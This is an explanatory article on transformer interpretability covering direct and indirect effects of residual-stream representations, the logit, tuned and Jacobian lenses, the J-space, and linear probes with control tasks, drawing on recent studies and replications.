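# Whether a language model's output depends on its internal representations directly or through intermediate layers

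## What it means for an internal concept to act on the output directly

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and the numbers inside those layers carry recognisable information, such as the language of a passage, the length of the current line or the topic of a question. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from these numbers how a network arrives at its output.

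Suppose researchers find the concept "Spanish" in the middle layers of a model. The concept acts on the output directly if the model's last step uses it unchanged to predict the next word. It acts indirectly if it affects the next word only through what later layers compute from it. It may also have no effect on the next word. A concept that later layers still have to process is not yet a prediction, and removing it can change answers in which its name never appears. Researchers therefore need to know which case applies before they can conclude much from finding a concept in the middle layers.

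### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one run of a transformer from text to probabilities is called a forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of a forward pass.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in an embedding matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and updates layer by layer. The vector's length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

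Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block (also called the MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at that position. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length and adds the result to the stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming it or retrieving facts. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it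 multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result.

Modern models normalize the vector before each component to keep its entries in a workable range. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the newer RMSNorm only rescales them.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A sampling rule then draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page, uses an example in which the input is "Miles Davis plays the" and the output is "trumpet".

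A language model predicts the next token using only the logits at the last position, which is also the one position whose attention heads can access the whole text (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

### What follows from addition

Write x(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) for what the attention heads of that layer add and F(ℓ) for what its feed-forward block adds. Then

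x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

where A(ℓ) depends on x(ℓ−1), and F(ℓ) depends on x(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ). Substituting each layer's line into the next, up to the last layer L, gives

x(L) = x(0) + A(1) + F(1) + … + A(L) + F(L)

The unembedding, U, is linear, so it distributes over the sum:

logits = x(0)·U + A(1)·U + F(1)·U + … + A(L)·U + F(L)·U

Every component thus has its own term in the final scores. A vector that layer 20 adds at the last position is still part of the sum that the unembedding is applied to, whatever later layers do. But x(20), which includes this vector, is also the input to layer 21, so A(21), F(21) and everything after them depend on it. The vector's direct effect is its effect on the scores through its own term, and its indirect effect is its effect through the later terms. A later section gives the formulas.

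Suppose layer 20 writes a vector whose dot product with the "trumpet" column of the unembedding is 2.0 and with the "piano" column is 0.5. On its own, this vector widens the gap between the two logits by 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "trumpet" over "piano" by about 4.5. Suppose also that the feed-forward block of layer 25 responds to the vector by writing another one, which widens the gap by a further 3. Deleting layer 20's vector and rerunning the model then shrinks the gap by 4.5. One third of that effect is direct and two thirds is indirect, but the rerun alone does not show this split.

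*Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, at least in a standard transformer with normalization folded into the other weights. The vector can therefore affect the output only through its own term, through later components, or both.

Four qualifications apply to this tidy sum.

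- Position matters. The "own term" of a vector at an earlier position goes into the logits of that earlier position. It can reach the next token only if an attention head copies something from it to the last position, so by this definition its effect on the next token is always indirect.
- Information stays in the stream only until another component removes it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, saw hints of this: some neurons have output weights that nearly reverse their input weights, which would cancel whatever they respond to. The original term is still in the sum, but a matching negative term now stands beside it.
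- The final normalization divides by a number that depends on the whole stream, so deleting one term slightly rescales all the others. Researchers usually hold that number constant for a given input and treat the sum as exact.
- The readout does not weigh all directions equally. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for components to pass information to one another.

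*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) starts from the observation that a model computes in thousands of dimensions, but its prediction can be read only where the residual stream aligns with the unembedding. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the variation closest to the prediction was spread over fewer than about ten independent directions (an effective rank in single digits). A layer can therefore write a lot of information to the stream that has almost no direct effect on the output but that later layers can use.

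### The path from embedding to unembedding

Elhage and colleagues begin with the most direct case, a model with no layers. It looks up the current token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding to produce its output. Because nothing moves information between positions, the model can learn only bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which.

In a model with layers, this direct path remains as the term x(0)·U, the part of the logits that comes from the last token's embedding without passing through any intermediate component. It can still represent only bigram statistics. Other components also predict some of these statistics, so the direct path tends to represent the ones that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

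Adding attention heads lengthens the list of paths. Take a stripped-down model of two layers with one head each, and write H₁ and H₂ for the matrices that the heads apply. Ferrando and colleagues multiply it out:

logits = x·U + x·H₁·U + x·H₂·U + x·H₁·H₂·U

H₁'s output appears in two terms, one where it goes directly to the unembedding and one where it passes through H₂ first. A one-layer model has only the single-head paths, which are limited in a recognisable way. Each head can raise a token's score based on the current token and one earlier token, but only in a factored way. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

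Two layers can do something that no sum of separate heads could. In their small two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found what they named induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability of that token coming next. It depends on a first-layer head that marks each position with information about the previous token, because these marks determine where the induction head attends. The four-term formula above leaves out this kind of indirect effect because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

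The algebra of the sum also holds in real models, since it follows from the architecture, but the full expansion into paths does not. Elhage and colleagues removed the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and ignored normalization. A feed-forward block's function is nonlinear, so one cannot multiply through it, and in a full model one has to find the indirect paths by experiment instead of reading them off the weights.

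### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually connect the vectors discussed so far to concepts through the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space (the space of all values that an internal vector can take). According to Barez and colleagues, this implies that projecting an activation onto the direction measures roughly how much of the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions and nothing else, while under the weak version only some concepts are represented this way.

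The concept is represented by a direction rather than a single entry of the vector because the residual stream's coordinate axes are arbitrary. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically.

If a concept is a direction, as the hypothesis holds, its direct effect on a token's logit can be defined precisely as the amount of the concept present times the dot product of that direction with the token's unembedding column. The evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis is good. Simple linear classifiers recover many concepts from activations, and adding single directions steers behaviour in predictable ways. But Barez and colleagues also list representations that are not linear, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in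 some settings. Researchers have found a single direction that steers refusal, the behaviour in which a model declines a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show the direction is the model's only representation of refusal. Likewise, if an experiment removes one direction for a concept and sees no change, the model may still represent that concept in other ways.

### Three questions that sound like one

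When people ask whether a concept acts directly, they may have any of these in mind:

1. Route. Does the representation change the logits through its own term in the sum, or through what later components compute from it?
2. Format. Does the representation already lie along the directions that the unembedding turns into the matching word?
3. Intermediate concept. Does the model get to its answer by way of something that neither the question nor the answer mentions, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has?

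A concept can match the output's format and still affect the output indirectly. For example, a direction for "Spanish" might match the format perfectly and directly raise the logit of the word "Spanish". But if the prompt asks how speakers of the passage's language say hello, the right answer is "Hola", and raising the logit of "Spanish" doesn't help. Any effect the direction has on "Hola" has to come through later layers.

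*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes an experiment close to this one. It used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that ranks vocabulary tokens by the average effect an activation has on present and later outputs. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short prose passages and set four kinds of task on each: name the language, answer a question that depends on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" across the question tokens. The named language changed to French, and the famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish, and the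 model still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage.

For the same passage, the readable concept "Spanish" is the answer in one task, an unspoken step towards the answer in another, and apparently unused in the other two. This pattern held on nearly every trial across eight passages, though eight is a small set. The result is weak evidence about whether the concept acts on the output directly, because the swap was at the question tokens and any later component could use it from there. A continuation that stays Spanish shows only that this direction does not drive it. The model must also represent the language in some other form, because it can still write Spanish.

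A companion experiment found the reverse case, in which the model used a quantity that was not in a readable format. Given text with lines of fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters the line already has. But no number appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line length directly, numbers did appear in the lens, and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed the answer to 65.

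Whether a concept is in the output's format is also a matter of degree. The J-lens corrects for the different coordinates that earlier layers use, so a concept that is readable with the J-lens may still need later layers to convert it to the coordinates the unembedding uses. In the Spanish experiment, "readable" means readable after that correction.

### When the output becomes input

All of this describes one token. To write a sentence, the model appends each token it samples to the text and runs again, and the probability of the whole text is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Whether a representation acts directly therefore depends on which output token we mean, since it may have no effect on the next token but a considerable effect on one twenty tokens later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment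 in which researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" to its activations on the user's message. The model produced the word only at the point in its reply where it named the thought it had detected. Because the researchers had added the direction at earlier positions, attention had to carry its influence forward.

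The loop also lets information return to earlier layers through the text. Within a single pass, information moves only towards later layers, because an attention head in layer ℓ reads earlier positions as they stood after layer ℓ−1. What the last layers compute can reach the first layer only as a token. Models that write out their reasoning use this route. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the school-mathematics test GSM8K fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They think the written steps take over work that the model would otherwise have to do internally.

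### The order of the tests

Northeastern's course page warns that seeing a word in a middle layer doesn't show that the model uses it. The tests below start with easy observations and move on to experiments that can show whether the model uses the word.

1. Read the middle layers with a lens. If the concept's word ranks near the top, the representation is in, or close to, the output's format. If it does not, the concept may be absent or in another format.
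2. Train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the concept from the activations. Success where the lens fails points to information in a format that the output does not read. It is no evidence of use.
3. Change the representation and rerun the model. A changed answer means that the representation matters by some route. An unchanged answer suggests that it is idle for this task, unless another copy of the information does the work or later components make up for the loss.
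4. Change it again while holding all later components at their original values. Whatever change in the logits remains is direct. If the change disappears, later layers were responsible for it.
5. On a question that needs an unstated fact, swap that fact for another. An answer that shifts to fit the new fact favours an intermediate concept. One that stays put favours a shortcut from question to answer, or a swap that missed the representation.
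6. Compare many tasks and many depths. If the same kinds of work fall in the same groups of layers each time, and later groups depend on the results of earlier ones, that favours a layered account, on which successive groups of layers do successive jobs. If the work overlaps or changes order from task to task, it counts against one.

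## Reading intermediate layers in the model's own vocabulary

A lens translates an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. All three lenses in use finish the way the model does, by normalizing a vector and multiplying it by the unembedding. Before that step, the logit lens leaves the activation unchanged, the tuned lens applies a map trained for that layer, and the Jacobian lens applies the average effect of all later layers.

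The choice of lens can determine whether a concept seems to be present in a layer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares two lenses on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows filler words such as "been", "not" and "a" in the middle layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. Someone who checked layer 22 with only the logit lens would probably conclude that the model did not yet represent the spider there.

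### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. It treats the residual stream after layer ℓ as if it had come out of the last layer:

logit lens scores = norm(x(ℓ))·U

Here norm is the model's final normalization and U is the unembedding. A softmax would turn the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that applying norm and U directly to an intermediate layer amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero.

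The logit lens computes the sum that makes up the final logits, but only through layer ℓ. At the last position, its scores therefore show how much everything added to the residual stream up to that layer contributes directly to the final logits, apart from the rescaling by the normalization. A word with a top score already has a direct effect on the next token, although later layers may outweigh or cancel it.

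nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and found that the top guesses often made sense long before the last layer. Early layers gave nonsense or words of the right part of speech, and later ones refined the guess. After the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "autoregressive".

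In one exception, GPT-2 was given a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have carried some information about the word in a form that the lens did not show.

The method depends on the model keeping a stable format across layers, which isn't guaranteed. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vector arbitrarily at each layer. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would turn the middle layers into gibberish. Two features of real models give reason to expect a stable format. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction stays the same unless something changes it. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

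In some models the format is not stable enough for the lens to work. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the lens failed on GPT-Neo, and that keeping the model's last layer before unembedding helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues found that with BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. They also found that the lens was biased towards some tokens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. In most layers, its average prediction over a large amount of text differed from the model's average final output by 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other.

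The logit lens is still widely used, partly because it needs no fitting. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) packages it for the newer Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. The logit lens is a sensible choice for late layers, for a quick first look, and for seeing what would reach the output with no further processing, but a blank result in an early layer is not very informative.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues dropped the assumption of one fixed format and trained a conversion for each layer:

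tuned lens scores = norm(x(ℓ)·T(ℓ) + b(ℓ))·U

T(ℓ) is a square matrix that can rotate, stretch and mix the directions of layer ℓ, and b(ℓ) is a constant vector that makes up for what later layers add on average. Training leaves the model's weights frozen and adjusts T(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to bring the lens's probabilities closer to the model's final ones. It does this by minimizing the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The conversion starts as the identity, so before training the lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in all.

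The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens on every model tested, and with much less bias. In one example on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions. A conversion trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss in performance, which suggests that the format changes gradually across layers. A lens trained on a base model also worked well on a fine-tuned version of that model.

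The tuned lens still assumes that a single linear map plus a constant can convert one layer's format into the last layer's. A more serious problem is that it is trained to predict the final answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when a model works something out silently, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the intermediate step. Suppose that in the training text, activations that carry "spider" in a question about legs nearly always lead to "eight". The lens then does best by mapping those activations straight to "eight". It would show "eight" at a layer where the model had only reached "spider", so the model would seem to have the answer earlier than it did.

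The tuned lens draws on information that affects the model's output, not just on irrelevant correlations. Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's activations, which also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. However, the words the lens shows may be ones that later layers have yet to compute. The lens suits questions about how early the final answer becomes predictable. It can also be used to check logit-lens results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens made much difference to its results.

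### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, it shows how much a tiny increase in each entry of a vector at layer ℓ would change each entry of the final vector. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the activation at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian from that activation to the last layer's vector at position t, and to the one at every later position t′.
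3. Average these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one matrix, J(ℓ), for each layer.
4. To read a new activation, multiply it by J(ℓ), then normalize and unembed as usual.

In symbols:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂x(L) at t′ / ∂x(ℓ) at t, over prompts and over t′ ≥ t

J-lens scores = norm(x(ℓ)·J(ℓ))·U

The link to direct and indirect effects follows from the sum in the previous section. Where t′ = t, the last vector is x(ℓ) plus whatever the later layers add, so its derivative is

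I + ∂(A(ℓ+1) + F(ℓ+1) + … + A(L) + F(L)) / ∂x(ℓ)

The identity matrix I represents the direct path, and the other term covers every route through later components. When t′ is a later position, only the indirect routes remain. Setting J(ℓ) = I gives the logit lens, which therefore shows only direct effects. The J-lens also includes the average indirect effects. If a word ranks high with the J-lens but low with the logit lens, the activation tends to promote that word through later layers.

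The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on how a particular prompt uses a concept. In a question about legs, the concept "spider" might make the word "eight" more likely, and in a story it might make "web" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated texts, these effects mostly average out, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

Anthropic invited outside reviews of the work, which appear as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives another reason why the J-lens skips ahead less than a trained map. The trained map is fit by regression, so it captures whatever usually accompanies "basketball" by the last layer, including associations that later layers compute. The J-lens uses a derivative,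 which describes the effect of very slightly strengthening the representation of basketball, and such a small change does not trigger that extra processing.

The J-lens therefore assumes that later layers respond to small changes roughly linearly, and in roughly the same way across contexts. Neither assumption holds exactly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relaxes the second by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian within each cluster, and taking a weighted combination of the eight matrices.

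Fitting a lens takes about one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. Nanda reads Anthropic's own comparisons as showing that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. He and his collaborators used four prompts to fit a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 chips.

Many researchers download a lens instead of fitting one. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used lenses from the interpretability site Neuronpedia for its Qwen and Llama models. The site's Gemma lens had been fitted on the base model, so the researchers refitted it on the version they were studying. Fitting recipes also differ in ways that can matter. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) follows Anthropic's recipe, using 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and leaving out the first 16 positions of each. *J-lens / R-lens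 / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses, uses 25 prompts, leaves out four positions and computes the Jacobian to the second-to-last layer. In the looped transformer study, the standard fit failed on these models, which run the same layers several times, until the researchers computed the Jacobian to a different point in the model's computation.

The J-lens is the best choice for finding a concept in the middle layers that the model has computed but is not about to output. Running the logit lens as well takes almost no extra compute, and *Silent Dissent* uses both to read its activations.

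### The J-space

The J-lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's column in J(ℓ)·U. A token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's J-lens vector, up to normalization.

A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream (50,257 and 1,600 in the largest GPT-2), so its J-lens vectors could probably be combined to produce any activation, in many different ways. "The part of an activation made of J-lens vectors" would then be meaningless. To avoid this, Anthropic's researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. They chose that limit because about 25 vectors were meaningfully active at once.

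An algorithm picks the vectors that best approximate a given activation. The resulting sum is the activation's J-space component, and the rest lies outside the J-space. In the layers studied, this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so the J-lens misses most of what a model represents, even where the lens works well.

The name "J-space" can be confusing because the J-space is not a region of the network. It is also not a space in the usual mathematical sense, because the sum of two of its members may need up to 50 vectors and so fall outside it. Barez and colleagues instead use the term for the range of layers in which the lens works best.

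### Why the lenses agree in late layers and not in early ones

At the last layer, the J-lens and the logit lens are identical, because no layers remain and J(L) = I. A few layers earlier, J(ℓ) contains the identity and a few extra terms, and the two lenses still give similar lists of tokens. At still earlier layers, more components come between the activation and the output, and the lists diverge. In about the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, even the J-lens gives mostly noise.

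The usual explanation is that the format changes with depth, so the direction for "spider" at layer 10 differs from the one the unembedding uses. Belrose and colleagues found independent support for this by comparing the covariance of activations (how the entries vary together) between pairs of layers. The covariances differed more when the layers were further apart, and in some models they changed sharply just before the output.

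Format is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's researchers also built versions of the J-lens that count only the effect on the present output. By Nanda's reading, these scored only slightly better than the logit lens, which would mean that most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including future tokens. In his example, a model processing the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" looks up that he played basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear soon after, so a lens that considers only the next token will tend to miss it. However, Anthropic's researchers report that the present-token version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers. The researchers' scores would not capture this if the concepts stay in the stream until late layers. Format and future tokens probably both contribute, but a gap between the two lists does not show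 how much each does.

*MicroLens* (2026) tested the difference by changing activations. To make the model say a word, the researchers added the direction that each lens assigns to that word at the last token. With the logit lens direction, the target became the top prediction for at least 90% of items on every task from layers 6 to 8 onwards. With the J-lens direction, this happened only from layers 22 to 30, where the two directions coincide. The paper attributes this to the logit lens direction travelling almost unchanged along the residual connections to the output. The J-lens direction worked far better for replacing one fact with another that later layers still had to use. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as mainly a decoding tool with little use for interventions, but its success in making the model say a word is a clear exception. That success also fits the algebra, since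 the logit lens is built from the direct path to the output.

Some of the disagreement in early layers is error in the J-lens. The R-lens, a variant from August 2026, uses the same model and averaging. It simplifies the derivatives of the normalization and the feed-forward blocks, so less error builds up on the way back through the layers, and it gives clearer lists in early layers. Changing only the derivatives should not have helped if the early layers held nothing readable.

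### The J-lens outside its first paper

Nanda's team repeated several of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. The outcome was mixed:

- The lens found the English word for a concept in a prompt written in another language, and the intended word behind a misspelling.
- For concepts that a passage suggests without naming them, scores were low. Nanda still counts this as a success, because the test accepted only one answer per passage and related words ranked well above the rest.
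- When the team told the model to hold something in mind, the concept appeared in the lens with moderate reliability.
- On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate fact changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. That is what one would expect if the lens had only found an early form of the answer.
- The experiments on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed.

Nanda attributes the two-hop result to questions that were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. He suggests that the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may come from replication mistakes or a weaker model. These explanations are plausible but untested. He is convinced of the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read, but is much less sure of the details. His evidence doesn't rely on Anthropic's models, but it isn't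 entirely independent of Anthropic, which shared a draft with him in advance.

Smaller studies give weaker support. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both lenses to Minerva-7B to look for answers the model had but did not give. In four cases only one lens found the answer, and each time it was the J-lens. With so few cases, this could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the J-lens on a harder task, predicting from the activations just before a reply whether the model would produce a particular marker. The score was the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Anthropic's list of words to look for, the lens had a median score of 0.531 across four sets of prompts. A longer list raised the median to 0.717, though the lens still did no better than guessing on one set. Because the activations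 were the same both times, much of the difference came from which words the researchers checked.

The least favourable result comes from a small test on GPT-2 by a self-described beginner. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and at the remaining layer it did better by only one rank (221 to 220). The implementation seems sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J(ℓ) was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurement. Using more prompts or leaving out more of the early positions did not change the outcome.

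That score measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model was about to produce, which is not what the J-lens is for. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" at a range of layers partway through the word "crookedly", and switched to the next token, "edly", only in the final layers. Under the score used on GPT-2, every layer that showed "orange" would count as a failure.

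The second score in the same test, the probability each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text, is harder to discount because the J-lens is supposed to reflect future outputs. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens's probabilities were thousands of times lower than the logit lens's at every distance. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from the first token to the fifth. The score still doesn't quite test Anthropic's claim, which is about what an activation tends to make a model say across many contexts, and "orange" never appeared in the copied sentence either. A lens can also rank tokens well but score badly because it gives too much probability to the wrong ones. Even so, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, although one would expect a lens that includes future effects to do better than one that ignores them.

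It is unclear how far this result applies to other models. The two versions of GPT-2 have 124 and 355 million parameters, and Belrose and colleagues name GPT-2 as a model on which the logit lens works reasonably well. Size alone may not explain the result, because *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that the J-lens did better than the logit lens in the middle layers of a model with 0.8 billion parameters, only about twice as large as GPT-2 medium. The tutorial measured whether unspoken intermediate concepts became readable, which is closer to the method's purpose. On the hardest tasks, such as rhyme planning, neither lens found much (0.039 against 0.031). Both tests are small and self-published, but together they suggest that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly and, at least in some small models, finds intermediate concepts somewhat better than the logit lens does.

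### Common words and lucky hits

A lens can score well by favouring common tokens. In the GPT-2 test, both lenses added a fixed amount to each token's score, and that amount had a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J(ℓ), the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers because it favoured filler tokens, which are often the right answer. Its top tokens across 60 prompts were just nine different fillers, such as commas and spaces.

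Tokens with longer unembedding vectors also reach the top of a list more often, because longer vectors give larger scores, both positive and negative. Nanda raises this as a possible reason why English words appear so often in the lens when the prompt is in another language.

Comparing a word's rank with its rank on prompts where the concept should be missing helps show whether the word ranks high only because it is common. Anthropic's researchers made this comparison in the experiment on holding a thought in mind. The target word almost never came up without the instruction, so its frequency alone cannot explain why it appeared with the instruction. Lists of striking words picked out by eye don't rule out that explanation.

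### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses rank single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to get from "black hole" to "event horizon", but the J-lens can show only "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would give the same result. Researchers often use only the first token of each important word, as in *Silent Dissent*.

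Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model itself complete each into a phrase, with the original prompt as context. It then places each phrase in a fixed text, "Remember the following concept in your mind", followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. The activations on that fact, minus their usual values, give a direction for the whole phrase. The method then ranks the phrases and ordinary tokens together by how well their directions match the original activation.

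The researchers tested the method on five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 sentences that each hint at a multi-token concept without naming it. The right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the method used the J-lens and 54.5% when it used the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens, an earlier method that relies on a fixed list of concepts. Most failures happened in the first stage. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases on every model.

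Because the model has the prompt when it suggests phrases, it could infer the concept from the text alone, whether or not the activation contains it. Gong and colleagues tested for this by changing only the activation and keeping the candidates fixed, and the ranking changed sharply. They also point out that the model may not represent a black hole on the way to its answer even when a sentence implies one, so some of the misses may not be failures of the method.

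### What a readable word leaves open

None of these lenses shows that the model uses a word on the current prompt. The J-lens comes closest because its matrix records causal effects, but those effects are averaged over other texts. In Anthropic's experiment with Spanish passages, the word was about as readable in tasks that did not depend on it as in tasks that did. With the logit lens, a word can rank high even if later layers cancel its contribution.

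A blank result is even weaker evidence. The concept may take several tokens to express, or be in a format that the lens doesn't convert, like the running count of characters that Claude used to decide where to break lines. For these reasons, Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

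## Checking what a layer encodes with probes

Researchers use probes to check whether a layer contains information that a lens has missed. A lens uses the same conversion for every word in the vocabulary, while a probe learns a conversion for one property. But because the probe is trained on the correct answers, part of its success may come from what it learned in training rather than from what the model encodes.

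### Training a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents how many times the letter p occurs in a word.

1. Label a set of words with the right count, so that "apple" gets 2, and put each word into a prompt.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream at one layer and one position. The position matters as much as the layer, because the vector at a token reflects only the text up to that token.
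3. Train a matrix W with one column for each possible count. The probe's scores are x(ℓ)·W, and it predicts the count with the highest score. Training adjusts W to make the right counts more probable and leaves the model's weights alone.
4. Test the probe on words that it did not see in training.
5. Train the same kind of probe on the input embeddings. If it does equally well there, the property was available before the layers did any work.
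6. Train it once more on random labels, as a control.

The formula is close to that of the logit lens, with a trained W in place of the unembedding. To predict a quantity instead of a category, researchers fit a single column plus a constant and report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a more powerful classifier could compute a property that the layer doesn't already encode. Later components also read the residual stream through a matrix, so whatever a linear probe can extract is at least available to them.

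### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech could score well just by recognising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabel the whole text accordingly. If "walk" happens to get "adjective", every "walk" in the training and test data is an adjective. The labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe should be able to learn them only by memorizing words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

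selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

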